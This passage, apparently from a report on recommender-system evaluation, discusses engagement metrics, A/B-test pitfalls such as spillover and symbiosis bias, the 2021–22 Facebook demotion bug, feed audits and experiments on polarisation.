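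Some evidence supports this defence. YouTube once lowered the rank of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above the comparison group's. At least in that case, the audience's longer-term behaviour favoured better content.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user visits a platform whenever the expected benefit is above zero. Retention would therefore drop if a feed became so moreish that people quit, but not if the benefit fell from 10 to 1. Some people even stay on a platform that they would prefer did not exist. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises much of the work on "long-term value" because it still measures value by retention and continued use.

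A second argument for engagement is that surveys are worse. Few people answer them, so companies have to predict everyone else's answers. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported that the correlation between its predictions and real answers was typically only about 0.2. Answers also depend on the wording. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that most answers are a four or a five out of five, and people answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. *Ranking by engagement* describes platforms trying several wordings and choosing one by how well the answers match their own measures of quality and sensitivity, which lets a company present its own judgment as its users' wishes.

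A company can reduce random errors in surveys by averaging many answers, but averaging doesn't reduce a consistent bias in engagement. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asked viewers how well a video matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules had marked a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) also reports that a survey-based measure improved engagement and retention on a social media platform.

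If gains like these are common, companies can move towards what users want without losing money. But companies had good reason to adopt and publish these results. A survey measure that made people happier but led them to leave sooner would have been much less attractive to them. Meta's question also differs from the one in the video example, because someone interested in gossip could honestly give the gossip video the top rating and still regret the minute spent watching it.

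The hardest objection to judging a feed by something other than engagement is that someone has to choose the alternative. *Ranking by engagement* reports that engineers often regard judgments of quality as paternalistic, and that users express fairly positive attitudes towards content that companies consider sensitive, such as hyper-partisan politics. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the ones that count. *Recommended Selves* (2026) offers a less paternalistic reason to look beyond clicks. People have second-order preferences, or preferences about their own preferences, which their behaviour doesn't reveal. Someone who always clicks on gossip may wish they weren't so easily drawn in, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them.

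Asking people about their feed can change what they think of it. One young adult interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) realised during the conversation that the feed "isn't always something I care about or agree with". Whoever writes the questions therefore has some influence over what people conclude. Engagement measures also depend on someone's judgement, since an engineer at X had to decide that a reply counts ten times as much as a like.

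Engagement measures the quality of some content better than others. *Ranking by engagement* compares relying on it to selling apples by their looks. People can judge a joke or a picture on the spot, so their immediate reaction is a reasonable guide. Ranking factual claims by reactions will favour those that sound exciting, whether or not they are true, because people can't judge a claim's truth on the spot.

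### Functional misalignment and collective harm

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, tries to explain wrong objectives and collective harms together. Functional misalignment is a structural mismatch between what a system optimises and what people want, need or value. The word "functional" matters because the system works as designed. Lerman describes three mechanisms behind it:

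- Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgments, so models learn mostly from them.
- Feedback loops can turn small initial differences into large ones.
- Across millions of people, these loops produce effects that nobody chose, such as hostility between groups.

MusicLab, an earlier experiment that Lerman discusses, shows the last two mechanisms without any personalisation. Participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by previous downloads. Songs that became popular early gained visibility and then more downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between groups with identical settings, and its quality, as measured by listeners who saw no ranking, predicted its success poorly. The researchers could detect the problem only by comparing whole groups, not by looking at one listener's choices.

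The idea is most useful for ruling out remedies, because a bad feed is not always a malfunction that can be patched. More data about clicks won't help if clicks are the wrong thing to learn from, and a more accurate model may make the feed worse by optimising the wrong objective more effectively. Publishing the ranking doesn't change what it optimises.

Lerman's paper is conceptual, presents no new data, and covers topics ranging from polarisation to eating disorders. Lerman acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes poor mental health. Ranking changes have small measured effects on such broad outcomes, typically moving well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. They warn against concluding that platforms have no effect, because experiments on individual users don't capture how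 publishers adapt to a ranking.

Milli and colleagues' results are a partial test of Lerman's account. If impulsive reactions were the main source of political hostility in feeds, ranking posts by readers' considered answers should have removed much of it. That ranking reduced anger, but hostility towards the other political side stayed about the same, and readers' feelings about that side did not differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking. Some people apparently want one-sided politics even when asked directly, so a feed that showed users exactly what they endorse could still do collective harm.

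## Looking for a failure from inside the company

A company is best placed to find out how its feed affects people. Its staff have the code and the logs of what every user saw, and they can give two groups of users different feeds and compare the results. A failure they miss is likely to be hard for anyone to find.

### Dashboards and alerts

Engineers monitor a live feed on dashboards that chart numbers such as clicks per visit or reports per thousand posts. An alert goes off when a number crosses a preset threshold. This works well for sudden failures that affect everybody. If a faulty update leaves half of all feeds empty, clicks collapse and an engineer can be alerted within minutes.

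Averages hide failures in a small part of the feed. If a fault halves the clicks on 2% of recommendations, total clicks fall by only 1%, which could easily be an ordinary difference between two weekdays. Clicks also take days to collect. Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe how engineers at the US retailer Target tried to get around both problems by having a language model regularly score samples of live recommendations from 1 to 10 for relevance. The model gave the lowest score to diapers and oven cleaner that the shop had recommended to go with a six-pack of flavoured beer. A second prompt then sorted the bad recommendations by likely cause. In just over six months the engineers confirmed two defects this way, and the fix for one of them reduced alerts by 76.4% in an offline test.

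Target's engineers chose a version of the prompt that produced fewer alerts, partly so that reviewers could keep up. On recommendations that experts had already labelled, this version flagged 20.3% instead of 24.1%. It caught only 58% of the bad recommendations, down from 75%, and nearly half of its alerts were wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, lists alert fatigue among the field's open problems, along with the lack of consensus on what to monitor.

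Target's system also relies on a fairly clear standard, since most people can tell that oven cleaner doesn't go with beer. There is no such standard for anger, so if a ranking makes people angrier and they comment more, engagement metrics rise and no alert goes off.

### Testing a change before launch

Dashboards can show that a number has moved, but not why. An A/B test can show whether a new version caused the change, because the platform assigns users to the new or old version at random, so a news event or a holiday affects both groups alike. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes a workshop with experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

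The more metrics a test measures, the more likely it is to produce a false alarm. At the usual 5% significance level, a change that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to affect any given metric. With eight independent metrics, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains that Spotify deals with this by allowing a change to launch only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail metric passes. A guardrail is a limit on a secondary metric. For example, a team trying to increase listening time might require evidence that cancellations haven't risen by more than a small margin.

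Spotify also uses deterioration metrics, which block a launch only if the test shows a significant worsening. These are much easier to pass than guardrails, which require evidence that a change is not harmful and so block the launch when data is lacking. With a deterioration metric, if a harm is rare or hard to measure, a small test will probably show nothing significant, and the change can launch.

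That protection makes it harder for harmless changes to pass. Suppose each guardrail has an 80% chance of passing when a change is harmless. With ten independent guardrails, a harmless change passes all of them only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. The company can fix this by testing on many more users or by having fewer guardrails. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), which sets out Spotify's decision rule, reports that experimenters hesitate to use certain metrics as guardrails because the test would need too many users. A metric meant to detect small effects on well-being would be an obvious candidate to leave out.

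### Asking users

Surveys can find harms that leave no clear trace in the logs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an automated classifier may not recognise harassment when it depends on who sent the message and what happened earlier between the two people. Meta's "tracking reach of integrity problems survey" asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had experienced problems such as bullying or misinformation in the past seven days. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying users reported less severe but no less common, so a count of incidents would have shown no improvement.

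Surveys need a lot of answers to detect small effects. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 15.7/d² answers, where d is the effect size in standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05, the upper end of the typical effect of ranking changes on well-being, takes about 6,300 answers per group. Detecting an effect of 0.01 takes 157,000, so if 2% of people respond, the company has to ask nearly 8 million people in each group. One internal Facebook document described measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

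Companies learn more by asking users about specific experiences than about general well-being. One platform found that it could reduce teenagers' unwanted contact from strangers, but could hardly raise their general well-being. When Instagram hid like counts in a test, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, with no effect on general well-being.

A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a few people. An average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them and no change for the rest. Diet videos may be fine for most viewers but bad for people with eating disorders, and staff will see this only if they think to analyse that group separately. Each extra group they analyse raises the chance of a false alarm.

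### Waiting longer

Most A/B tests last two weeks or less, which is often long enough. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. The workshop participants agreed that effects rarely change direction, and suspected that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories.

But the effect of a change does sometimes reverse over time, for example when the change affects content quality. Facebook once removed some of the usual quality terms from the feed ranking for a random group of users, including the terms that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else, so a two-week test would have favoured the worse feed. When YouTube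 did the opposite and demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell before it recovered.

Short tests can also get an effect's direction right but its size badly wrong. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test picks up only about 28% of it.

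A holdout avoids this problem because it runs for months or years. Twitter, for example, kept some users on a chronological feed starting in 2016. Holdouts are hard to sustain because engineers have to maintain an old version of the product, and the company has to withhold what it believes is a better one. Companies therefore tend to reserve them for their biggest changes and to end tests early when the results look very good or very bad. The reassuring evidence about short tests comes from the experiments that companies chose to continue, so it is less general than it seems. It is also mostly about business outcomes such as retention, which a test could predict perfectly without showing whether users had become lonelier.

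Many holdouts also test a bundle of changes. If a team adds twenty features over six months and withholds all of them from one group, the comparison measures their combined effect but doesn't show which feature caused the harm.

### When the comparison group changes too

Suppose a new ranking favours hostile posts. The users who have it see more of them and reply more, which encourages the authors to write more, and some of the new posts reach people who still have the old ranking. This is spillover, an effect of one user's treatment on other users, including those in the comparison group. Say that the number of hostile posts a user sees each day is

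exposure = 10 + 2 (if the user has the new ranking) + 6 × (share of other users who have it)

| Share of users with the new ranking | Exposure with it | Exposure without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | – |
| 1% | 12.06 | 10.06 | 2 |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 17.94 | 15.94 | 2 |
| 100% | 18 | – | – |

In a test on half the users, exposure is 15 in the group with the new ranking and 13 in the comparison group, a difference of 2. Launching the ranking to everyone raises exposure from 10 to 18, a change of 8. The test therefore misses three quarters of the effect. A larger test would miss just as much, because the difference is 2 whatever share of users gets the new ranking. A holdout has the same problem however long it lasts. Staff might notice that exposure in the comparison group rose from 10 to 13 during the test, but they would then need another way to rule out causes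 such as an election, which the comparison group was meant to do.

These numbers are invented, and the size of the spillover for any real feed is hard to know. One way to estimate it is to randomise whole communities. If everyone in one country gets the new ranking, nobody in another does, and the two countries have no contact, exposure is 18 in the first and 10 in the second, and the difference is the full effect of 8. If a fifth of the spillover crosses the border, exposure is 10 + 2 + 6 × 0.8 = 16.8 in the first country and 10 + 6 × 0.2 = 11.2 in the second. The difference of 5.6 is still too small, but much closer to 8. The result is less precise, though, because there are few countries and they differ in many ways.

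Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. If a video platform boosts half of its creators while viewers watch the same total number of videos, boosted creators might go from 50 views to 60 while the rest fall to 40. The test would show a gain of 20 views, but if the platform boosted everyone, they would all go back to 50. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) shows that this competition for exposure can make the estimate too high or too low, depending partly on which viewers the boosted items reach.

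### When both versions learn from the same data

Recommender systems keep learning during an A/B test. The versions being compared often learn from a shared log of all users' behaviour, so each learns partly from how users responded to the other. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

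In a simple case of their model, the old version gets 10 clicks per user. The new version shows more fresh videos, and learning which ones are good adds 4 clicks per user once everybody uses it. In a test on half the users, half of the shared data comes from the new version. Both versions learn from that data, so each gains 2 clicks and gets 12. The test shows no difference, and the company may abandon an improvement worth 4 clicks. The test could hide a harm in the same way if the new version's data made both versions worse.

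A partial remedy is to let each version learn only from its own users. In the same example, the new version then has half the data it would have after launch and gains 2 clicks, while the old version stays at 10. The test now shows a difference of 2 instead of zero, which is still half the true effect. Having less data may also make both versions perform worse, possibly by different amounts.

Brennan and colleagues found signs of this bias in a test on a large recommender system with millions of users. The company gave 25% of countries a version that promoted recently published content. In the other countries, people also watched more of the promoted content if their tastes were closer to those of the treated countries. Within the treated countries, this overlap in tastes made almost no difference, which fits the idea that the old version was learning from the new one. The researchers caution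 that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous proof.

Shared data may also make a temporary error last. In a simulation in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025), a model that ignored one input misread its training data for a day because that input had influenced the previous day's recommendations. The error normally cleared up as new data came in, but it persisted when the model was A/B tested against a version that still used the input and both versions trained on a common log.

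The bias may be small when a test changes very little. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a video platform that treated 10% of users and altered about 0.25% of their daily recommendations. The researchers argue that this limited the bias but did not eliminate it, and that any remaining bias would lead them to underestimate the effect. A company can't rely on this when it tests a major change to its ranking, which is when it most needs a reliable answer.

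### The Facebook demotion bug

All these difficulties concern subtle effects, but companies can also struggle with a plain malfunction. Facebook demotes posts by people who repeatedly break its rules (Meta, *content posted by repeat violators of our policies*). From October 2021 to March 2022, a bug intermittently stopped some of Facebook's demotions from working.

Most of what the public knows comes from an internal report that a journalist obtained and described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). According to the report, the bug entered the software in 2019 but had no noticeable impact until October 2021, when engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the feed. They couldn't find the cause, and the surge subsided after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the bug on 11 March 2022. Facebook had also failed to demote probable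 nudity, violence and Russian state media. The report called this a "massive ranking failure" that exposed as much as half of all feed views to potential "integrity risks". Facebook classed it as a level-one site event, one step below the level for emergencies such as a global outage.

The Verge wrote that views had risen by as much as 30%, and later clarified, with Facebook's confirmation, that this applied to accounts Facebook had designated repeat misinformation offenders. Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022) gave the same figure for demoted posts in general. Headlines put the duration at six months, although October to 11 March is at most about five and a half months.

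Meta confirmed the bug but disputed its importance. Its spokesman Joe Osborne told The Verge that demotion had worked inconsistently five times, and that each time the company's internal measures had risen only slightly and briefly. In a statement to Protocol, Meta said The Verge had "vastly overstated what this bug was". It said the bug had affected very few views, because most posts are not eligible for demotion, and that its other safeguards had remained in place. In *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, Carpenter (2022) noted that Osborne gave no data to support this.

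Both accounts may be accurate. If repeat offenders' posts normally made up 1% of feed views, a 30% rise would add only 0.3% to the total. "Half of all feed views" could refer to views where a demotion might have failed, nearly all of which would have contained nothing harmful. But the 1% is hypothetical, and Meta has not published the figure needed to check this explanation.

The bug is good evidence that tracing a failure can take much longer than noticing it. Facebook noticed the problem once its effects were visible, because the company tracked misinformation separately from total views. Engineers then took more than four months to fix it, even though the company ranked it as a high-priority crisis and they had the code, the logs and a written policy to compare the feed with. Profit probably doesn't explain the delay, since The Verge saw no sign of malicious intent and the fix needed no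 change of business strategy. The case gives less support to the rest of the argument about embedded learning systems, because the cause was an ordinary software bug and nothing in the reports suggests that a feedback loop or divided responsibility kept it going.

Other malfunctions have ended much sooner. Duffy reported in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels* that in February 2025, Instagram users began seeing videos of people being beaten or killed. Many complained publicly, and Meta announced a fix within about two days, without explaining the cause. These users could see that something was wrong, whereas a user in 2021 who saw a false story near the top of the Facebook feed couldn't have known that the company had meant to put it lower.

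How quickly companies usually fix such bugs is unknown, because they rarely publish the ones they catch. A bug that lasts for months and produces an alarming internal report is more likely to reach a journalist than one that an engineer fixes within hours, so Facebook's four or five months should not be taken as typical. But the case shows that a fault can last that long even when a company has noticed the problem and knows what the feed was supposed to do.

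## Looking for a failure from outside the company

Researchers outside a company don't have its logs and normally can't change its ranking. They can set up accounts and record what the feed shows, or ask real users to share what they see. These methods show what reaches people, but researchers need an experiment to learn how it affects them. They can run one with a browser extension that reorders users' feeds, on an imitation of the service, or together with the company. The law also lets a few researchers obtain internal data.

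Most of the large experiments have been about politics, especially affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards supporters of the other party. The evidence from outside the company is therefore much better on polarisation than on loneliness or sleep. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Test accounts

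An automated test account, or sock puppet, is controlled by a program that uses a service as a person would. Researchers decide what each account watches, so they can give two accounts different histories and compare the resulting feeds.

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues completed 323 such runs in three US states for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026). On its first day, each partisan account watched up to 400 videos favourable to one party. For the next six days it watched whatever TikTok recommended. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Most of the gap came from videos attacking the account's own party. Democratic accounts received anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, while Republican accounts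 received anti-Republican videos at a rate of 5.8%.

The skew remained after the researchers accounted for likes, comments, views and follower counts, but they couldn't tell whether it came from TikTok's ranking rules, the supply of videos or something else. They could classify only videos with English subtitles, which were 22.8% of the distinct videos recommended. An outsider can therefore show that two feeds differ without knowing whether anything has malfunctioned.

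Twitter never let outside programs retrieve a user's ranked timeline, even when much of its other data was free. For *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026) instead ran 20 test accounts during the 2022 midterm elections and got complete data from 18. Each account started by following one Senate candidate, then followed about a dozen more accounts a day. The researchers compared each account's ranked timeline with its chronological one. The ranking shifted content slightly to the right for every group of accounts, though whom an account followed mattered more. Twitter's own researchers had found a similar tilt in a randomised experiment, which suggests that a few test accounts can detect a real property of a ranking.

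These accounts never liked or replied to anything. That let Duskin and colleagues isolate the effect of whom an account follows, but it also removed the feedback loop between a reader and the feed. Adding automatic clicks only partly restores that loop, because a program that always opens the top recommendation shows where the ranking leads a reader who has no preferences.

One remedy is to copy the tastes of real people. In a 2024 study of YouTube, Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave test accounts the viewing histories of real users and then had some of the accounts switch to moderate videos. This let the researchers estimate what YouTube would have offered the same person if they had started choosing differently, which nobody can observe directly. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, report the study's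 main result, that the recommendations quickly "forgot" an extremist history. This is good evidence that YouTube doesn't trap people in whatever they once watched, but it doesn't show how many real viewers would switch to moderate videos.

Other audits of YouTube reach different conclusions. One with 100,000 test accounts argued that the recommendations led right-wing users to extreme content, while *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, which used 360 accounts, reports that the algorithm leans left. The studies trained their accounts differently and ran at different times, and YouTube changed its recommendations substantially in 2019. An audit tests the software only as it is at the time, and outsiders rarely know which version they tested.

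### Records from real users

Users can also donate their data, by downloading their history for researchers or by installing a plug-in that records what they see. These records reflect real tastes and habits. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, found that most studies had ignored personalisation and that only two of the most recent had used a plug-in to follow real users.

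Browsing records have weakened the popular claim that YouTube's recommendations lead people to extreme videos. Liu and colleagues describe one study that tracked the web browsing of a large representative sample and found that people often reached videos through links on other sites. Another study used browser plug-ins with a national sample and found that few people watched extreme channels, and those who did mostly subscribed to them already. Neither finding rules out that a recommendation first introduced the viewer to the channel, perhaps years before the recording began.

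Donated data can also miss the users researchers most need to study. If one user in a thousand is drifting towards extremist videos, a panel of 2,000 would contain about two of them, and perhaps fewer, since such users may be less willing than average to share their data with a university. Browser plug-ins miss what people do in mobile apps, where most social media use takes place.

### The 2020 election experiments

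The largest experiments needed the company's help. For the 2020 US election, Meta staff worked with 17 outside academics on a series of studies of Facebook and Instagram. One of these, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave randomly chosen volunteers a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and compared them with volunteers who kept the ranked feed. Columbia Journalism Review puts the sample at more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number on Instagram.

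The change had large effects on what people saw. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook was more than two-thirds higher in the chronological feed, and that of uncivil content almost half as large. People liked and commented less, and moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube. But the researchers found no significant difference in polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

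The researchers designed the study to detect effects on affective polarisation of 0.032 standard deviations (SD) or more. Affective polarisation in the US has risen by about 1.1 SD in four decades, or roughly 0.027 SD a year, so the experiment could probably have detected an effect not much larger than one year's average rise. Participants answered the attitude surveys about six weeks into the experiment on average, so the study was a fairly sensitive test of how six weeks without the ranking affects an individual.

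Several sister experiments also found no detectable effect on polarisation:

| Change | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months |
| No political advertisements | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks |
| Account deactivated | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks |

The figures for reshares come from Princeton SPIA (2023) and those for advertisements from *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. Another experiment reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and the researchers again found no measurable effect on polarisation or the other attitudes they had chosen in advance to study.

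Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who evaluated the researchers' collaboration with Meta, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. But he also said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence, and described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

### Emergency changes during the experiment

A year after Guess and colleagues published their study, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that the comparison group's feed had changed. Around the election, Meta made 63 "break-glass" changes, temporary emergency measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

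The public knows what some of these measures did, but not all. In *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, Jackson (2024) draws on a leaked memo that describes twelve of them, which he helped write for the congressional committee on the January 6th attack. One measure lowered a post's distribution in proportion to the software's confidence that the post was hate speech or incitement. Another acted on posts with keywords about voter fraud until Meta withdrew it on 30 November. Meta dropped several more in early December, while the experiment was still running, and brought them back after 6 January. Users with the ranked feed therefore had more than one version of it during the three months.

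Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to study views of news links over the year around the experiment. From 3 November, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of that difference.

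We can roughly estimate how much the emergency measures may have affected the result. For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had 59. If the measures had cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 (59/0.76) without them. Facebook's ordinary ranking would then still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but 22% less rather than 41%. However, the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and the measures covered only part of the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues add that election rumours may have surged at the same time, in which case the measures reduced untrustworthy content by more than 24%.

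The researchers stood by their results and, Jackson reports, replied that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta did. They had written in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about what it was doing and had no control over the paper's conclusions. *Science* printed the letter alongside an editorial, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). The journal's editor saw no need for a correction but wanted people who cited the paper before the next election to know about the problem, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

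The finding on polarisation holds up better than the finding on untrustworthy content. The average survey answer came close to election day, so most of the emergency measures had little time to influence it. The sister experiments, which changed the feed in quite different ways, also produced consistent results. It seems safe to conclude that switching one person to a chronological feed for a few weeks in late 2020 did not noticeably change how they felt about the other party. The claim that Facebook's usual ranking protects people from misinformation is much less safe, because the study didn't test the usual ranking.

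### A test on an imitation of YouTube

Liu and colleagues built their own video site, so they didn't need a platform's permission. The site looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations, but the researchers altered the recommendations. Participants answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. A week later, they watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four suggestions. Three of the four suggestions shared the political side of the video just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. After up to five videos, participants answered the questions again.

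A fourth experiment tested the idea that YouTube leads people down a "rabbit hole". Instead of letting people choose videos, it showed them a fixed sequence that either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme. The four experiments had 8,883 participants.

The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how long they watched, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The opening video did shift some answers from moderates, so the surveys could detect at least some persuasion. But sessions lasted between 15 and 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small, vulnerable group. They also say YouTube may have had radicalising effects before it changed its software in 2019. Their result counts against the claim that an evening of slanted recommendations radicalises ordinary viewers. Few specialists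 would have claimed this about so short a session, but some popular accounts of YouTube come close to it.

### Reordering a live feed

A browser extension lets outsiders experiment on a real platform without the company's help. When the user opens the site, the extension intercepts the posts, sends them to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order. The user keeps their own account, friends and habits.

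Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X in the summer of 2024 and reported it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, work that later appeared in *Science*. They thought earlier experiments might have found little because a chronological feed or fewer like-minded sources only indirectly changes how much hostile content people see. They therefore used a language model to check each political post for eight signs of hostility, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

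The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. It then moved hostile posts lower in the feed for some participants, added them for others, and changed nothing for the comparison groups.

| Hostile posts | Participants, including comparison group | Change in exposure | Warmth towards the other party (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
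| Fewer | 727 | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees (0.15 to 4.06) |
| More | 529 | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees (−4.79 to −0.17) |

Warmth changed in the expected direction both times, by amounts that Piccardi and colleagues equate with about three years of rising partisan hostility in the US. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few can have guessed what result the researchers hoped for. Engagement did not change significantly, although a study of this size could have missed a small drop.

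Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. Participants needed feeds with at least 5% political content, and politics made up 32% of what they saw. Someone who uses X for football would have had much less to gain. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the extra warmth lasted. Participants reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but not when they looked back on the week afterwards.

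*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) later recruited 9,386 people for a larger trial. It compared normal desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X with five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. Three of the alternatives had won a competition among researchers. One alternative ranked posts higher if they showed compassion or reasoning, and another did the same while ranking insults and outrage lower. A third replaced some political posts with ones that broke stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, a fourth replaced some with posts that both parties should find valuable, and the last added news from credible sources.

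Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. All five estimates were reductions, and two were significant individually: those for the ranking that also pushed down outrage (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD).

This supports Piccardi and colleagues' result but doesn't replicate it exactly, because the rankings and the measure were different. Piccardi and colleagues' change of about two degrees was in warmth towards the other party alone, whereas part of Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees came from participants feeling cooler towards their own side. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes in Stray and colleagues' trial, which found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other side or support for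 political violence. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Survey responses fell from 5,700 before the election to 3,739 before the inauguration in January, though dropout rates were similar in every group.

The new rankings reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but increased it on X by 0.32. On X, at least in desktop browsers, a less divisive feed did not reduce the time people spent. If that holds for all users, lost engagement is a poor explanation for why X hasn't adopted such a ranking.

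The trial is also compatible with the 2020 results. Its average effect of 0.027 SD is smaller than the 0.032 SD that Guess and colleagues had designed their study to detect, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size. A chronological feed is also only one possible alternative to engagement ranking. A later field experiment that switched X users between the ranked and chronological feeds didn't detect a change in affective polarisation either. The evidence is consistent with ranking having a small effect on hostility when it targets hostility directly, and almost none when it only orders posts by time.

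### What a short experiment can't rule out

According to Reason, Joshua Tucker, a leader of the 2020 project, said that its findings "cannot tell us what the world would have been like" without 10 to 15 years of social media. This is because the harm may build up over years, and much of it may reach a person through other people.

Suppose a ranking has added 0.03 SD of hostility a year for ten years. The total, 0.3 SD, would be more than a quarter of the rise in US polarisation since the late 1970s. Researchers then switch the ranking off for some users for six weeks. If the hostility those users have already built up stays with them, the experiment prevents only 0.03 × 6/52, or about 0.0035 SD, of further hostility. By the formula for survey sizes given earlier, researchers would need about 1.3 million answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

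Spillover makes the effect even harder to detect, because participants' friends keep the old ranking, and politicians and publishers keep writing for it. If two thirds of the yearly increase comes through other people, the experiment removes only the remaining third, or about 0.0012 SD, and each group would need about 12 million answers.

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their trial did, because people who see less hostility may share less of it and creators may adapt to the new ranking. That is plausible, but they couldn't measure either effect. A company could come closer to measuring them by randomising whole countries, but researchers using a browser extension could do the same only if most people in a country installed it.

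None of this is evidence that a large hidden effect exists. A ranking that did no harm would produce the same null results as the one in the example, and anyone can pick a yearly increase too small for any experiment so far to detect. Short experiments can also exaggerate a lasting effect if people react to a new feed and then get used to it. If harm builds up steadily, longer trials should tend to find larger effects, yet six months of new rankings did not produce a clearly larger change than one week of Piccardi and colleagues' treatment. The two trials differ too much for this comparison to settle whether harm builds up.

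Other evidence makes it unlikely that social media caused most of America's polarisation. The rise began about two decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it was steepest in the groups least likely to be online, and since then many countries with the same platforms have seen no comparable increase. These trends are quite compatible with a moderate contribution from ranked feeds. They also provide very little evidence about other slow harms, most of which have no forty-year series of surveys for comparison.

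### Access to internal data by law

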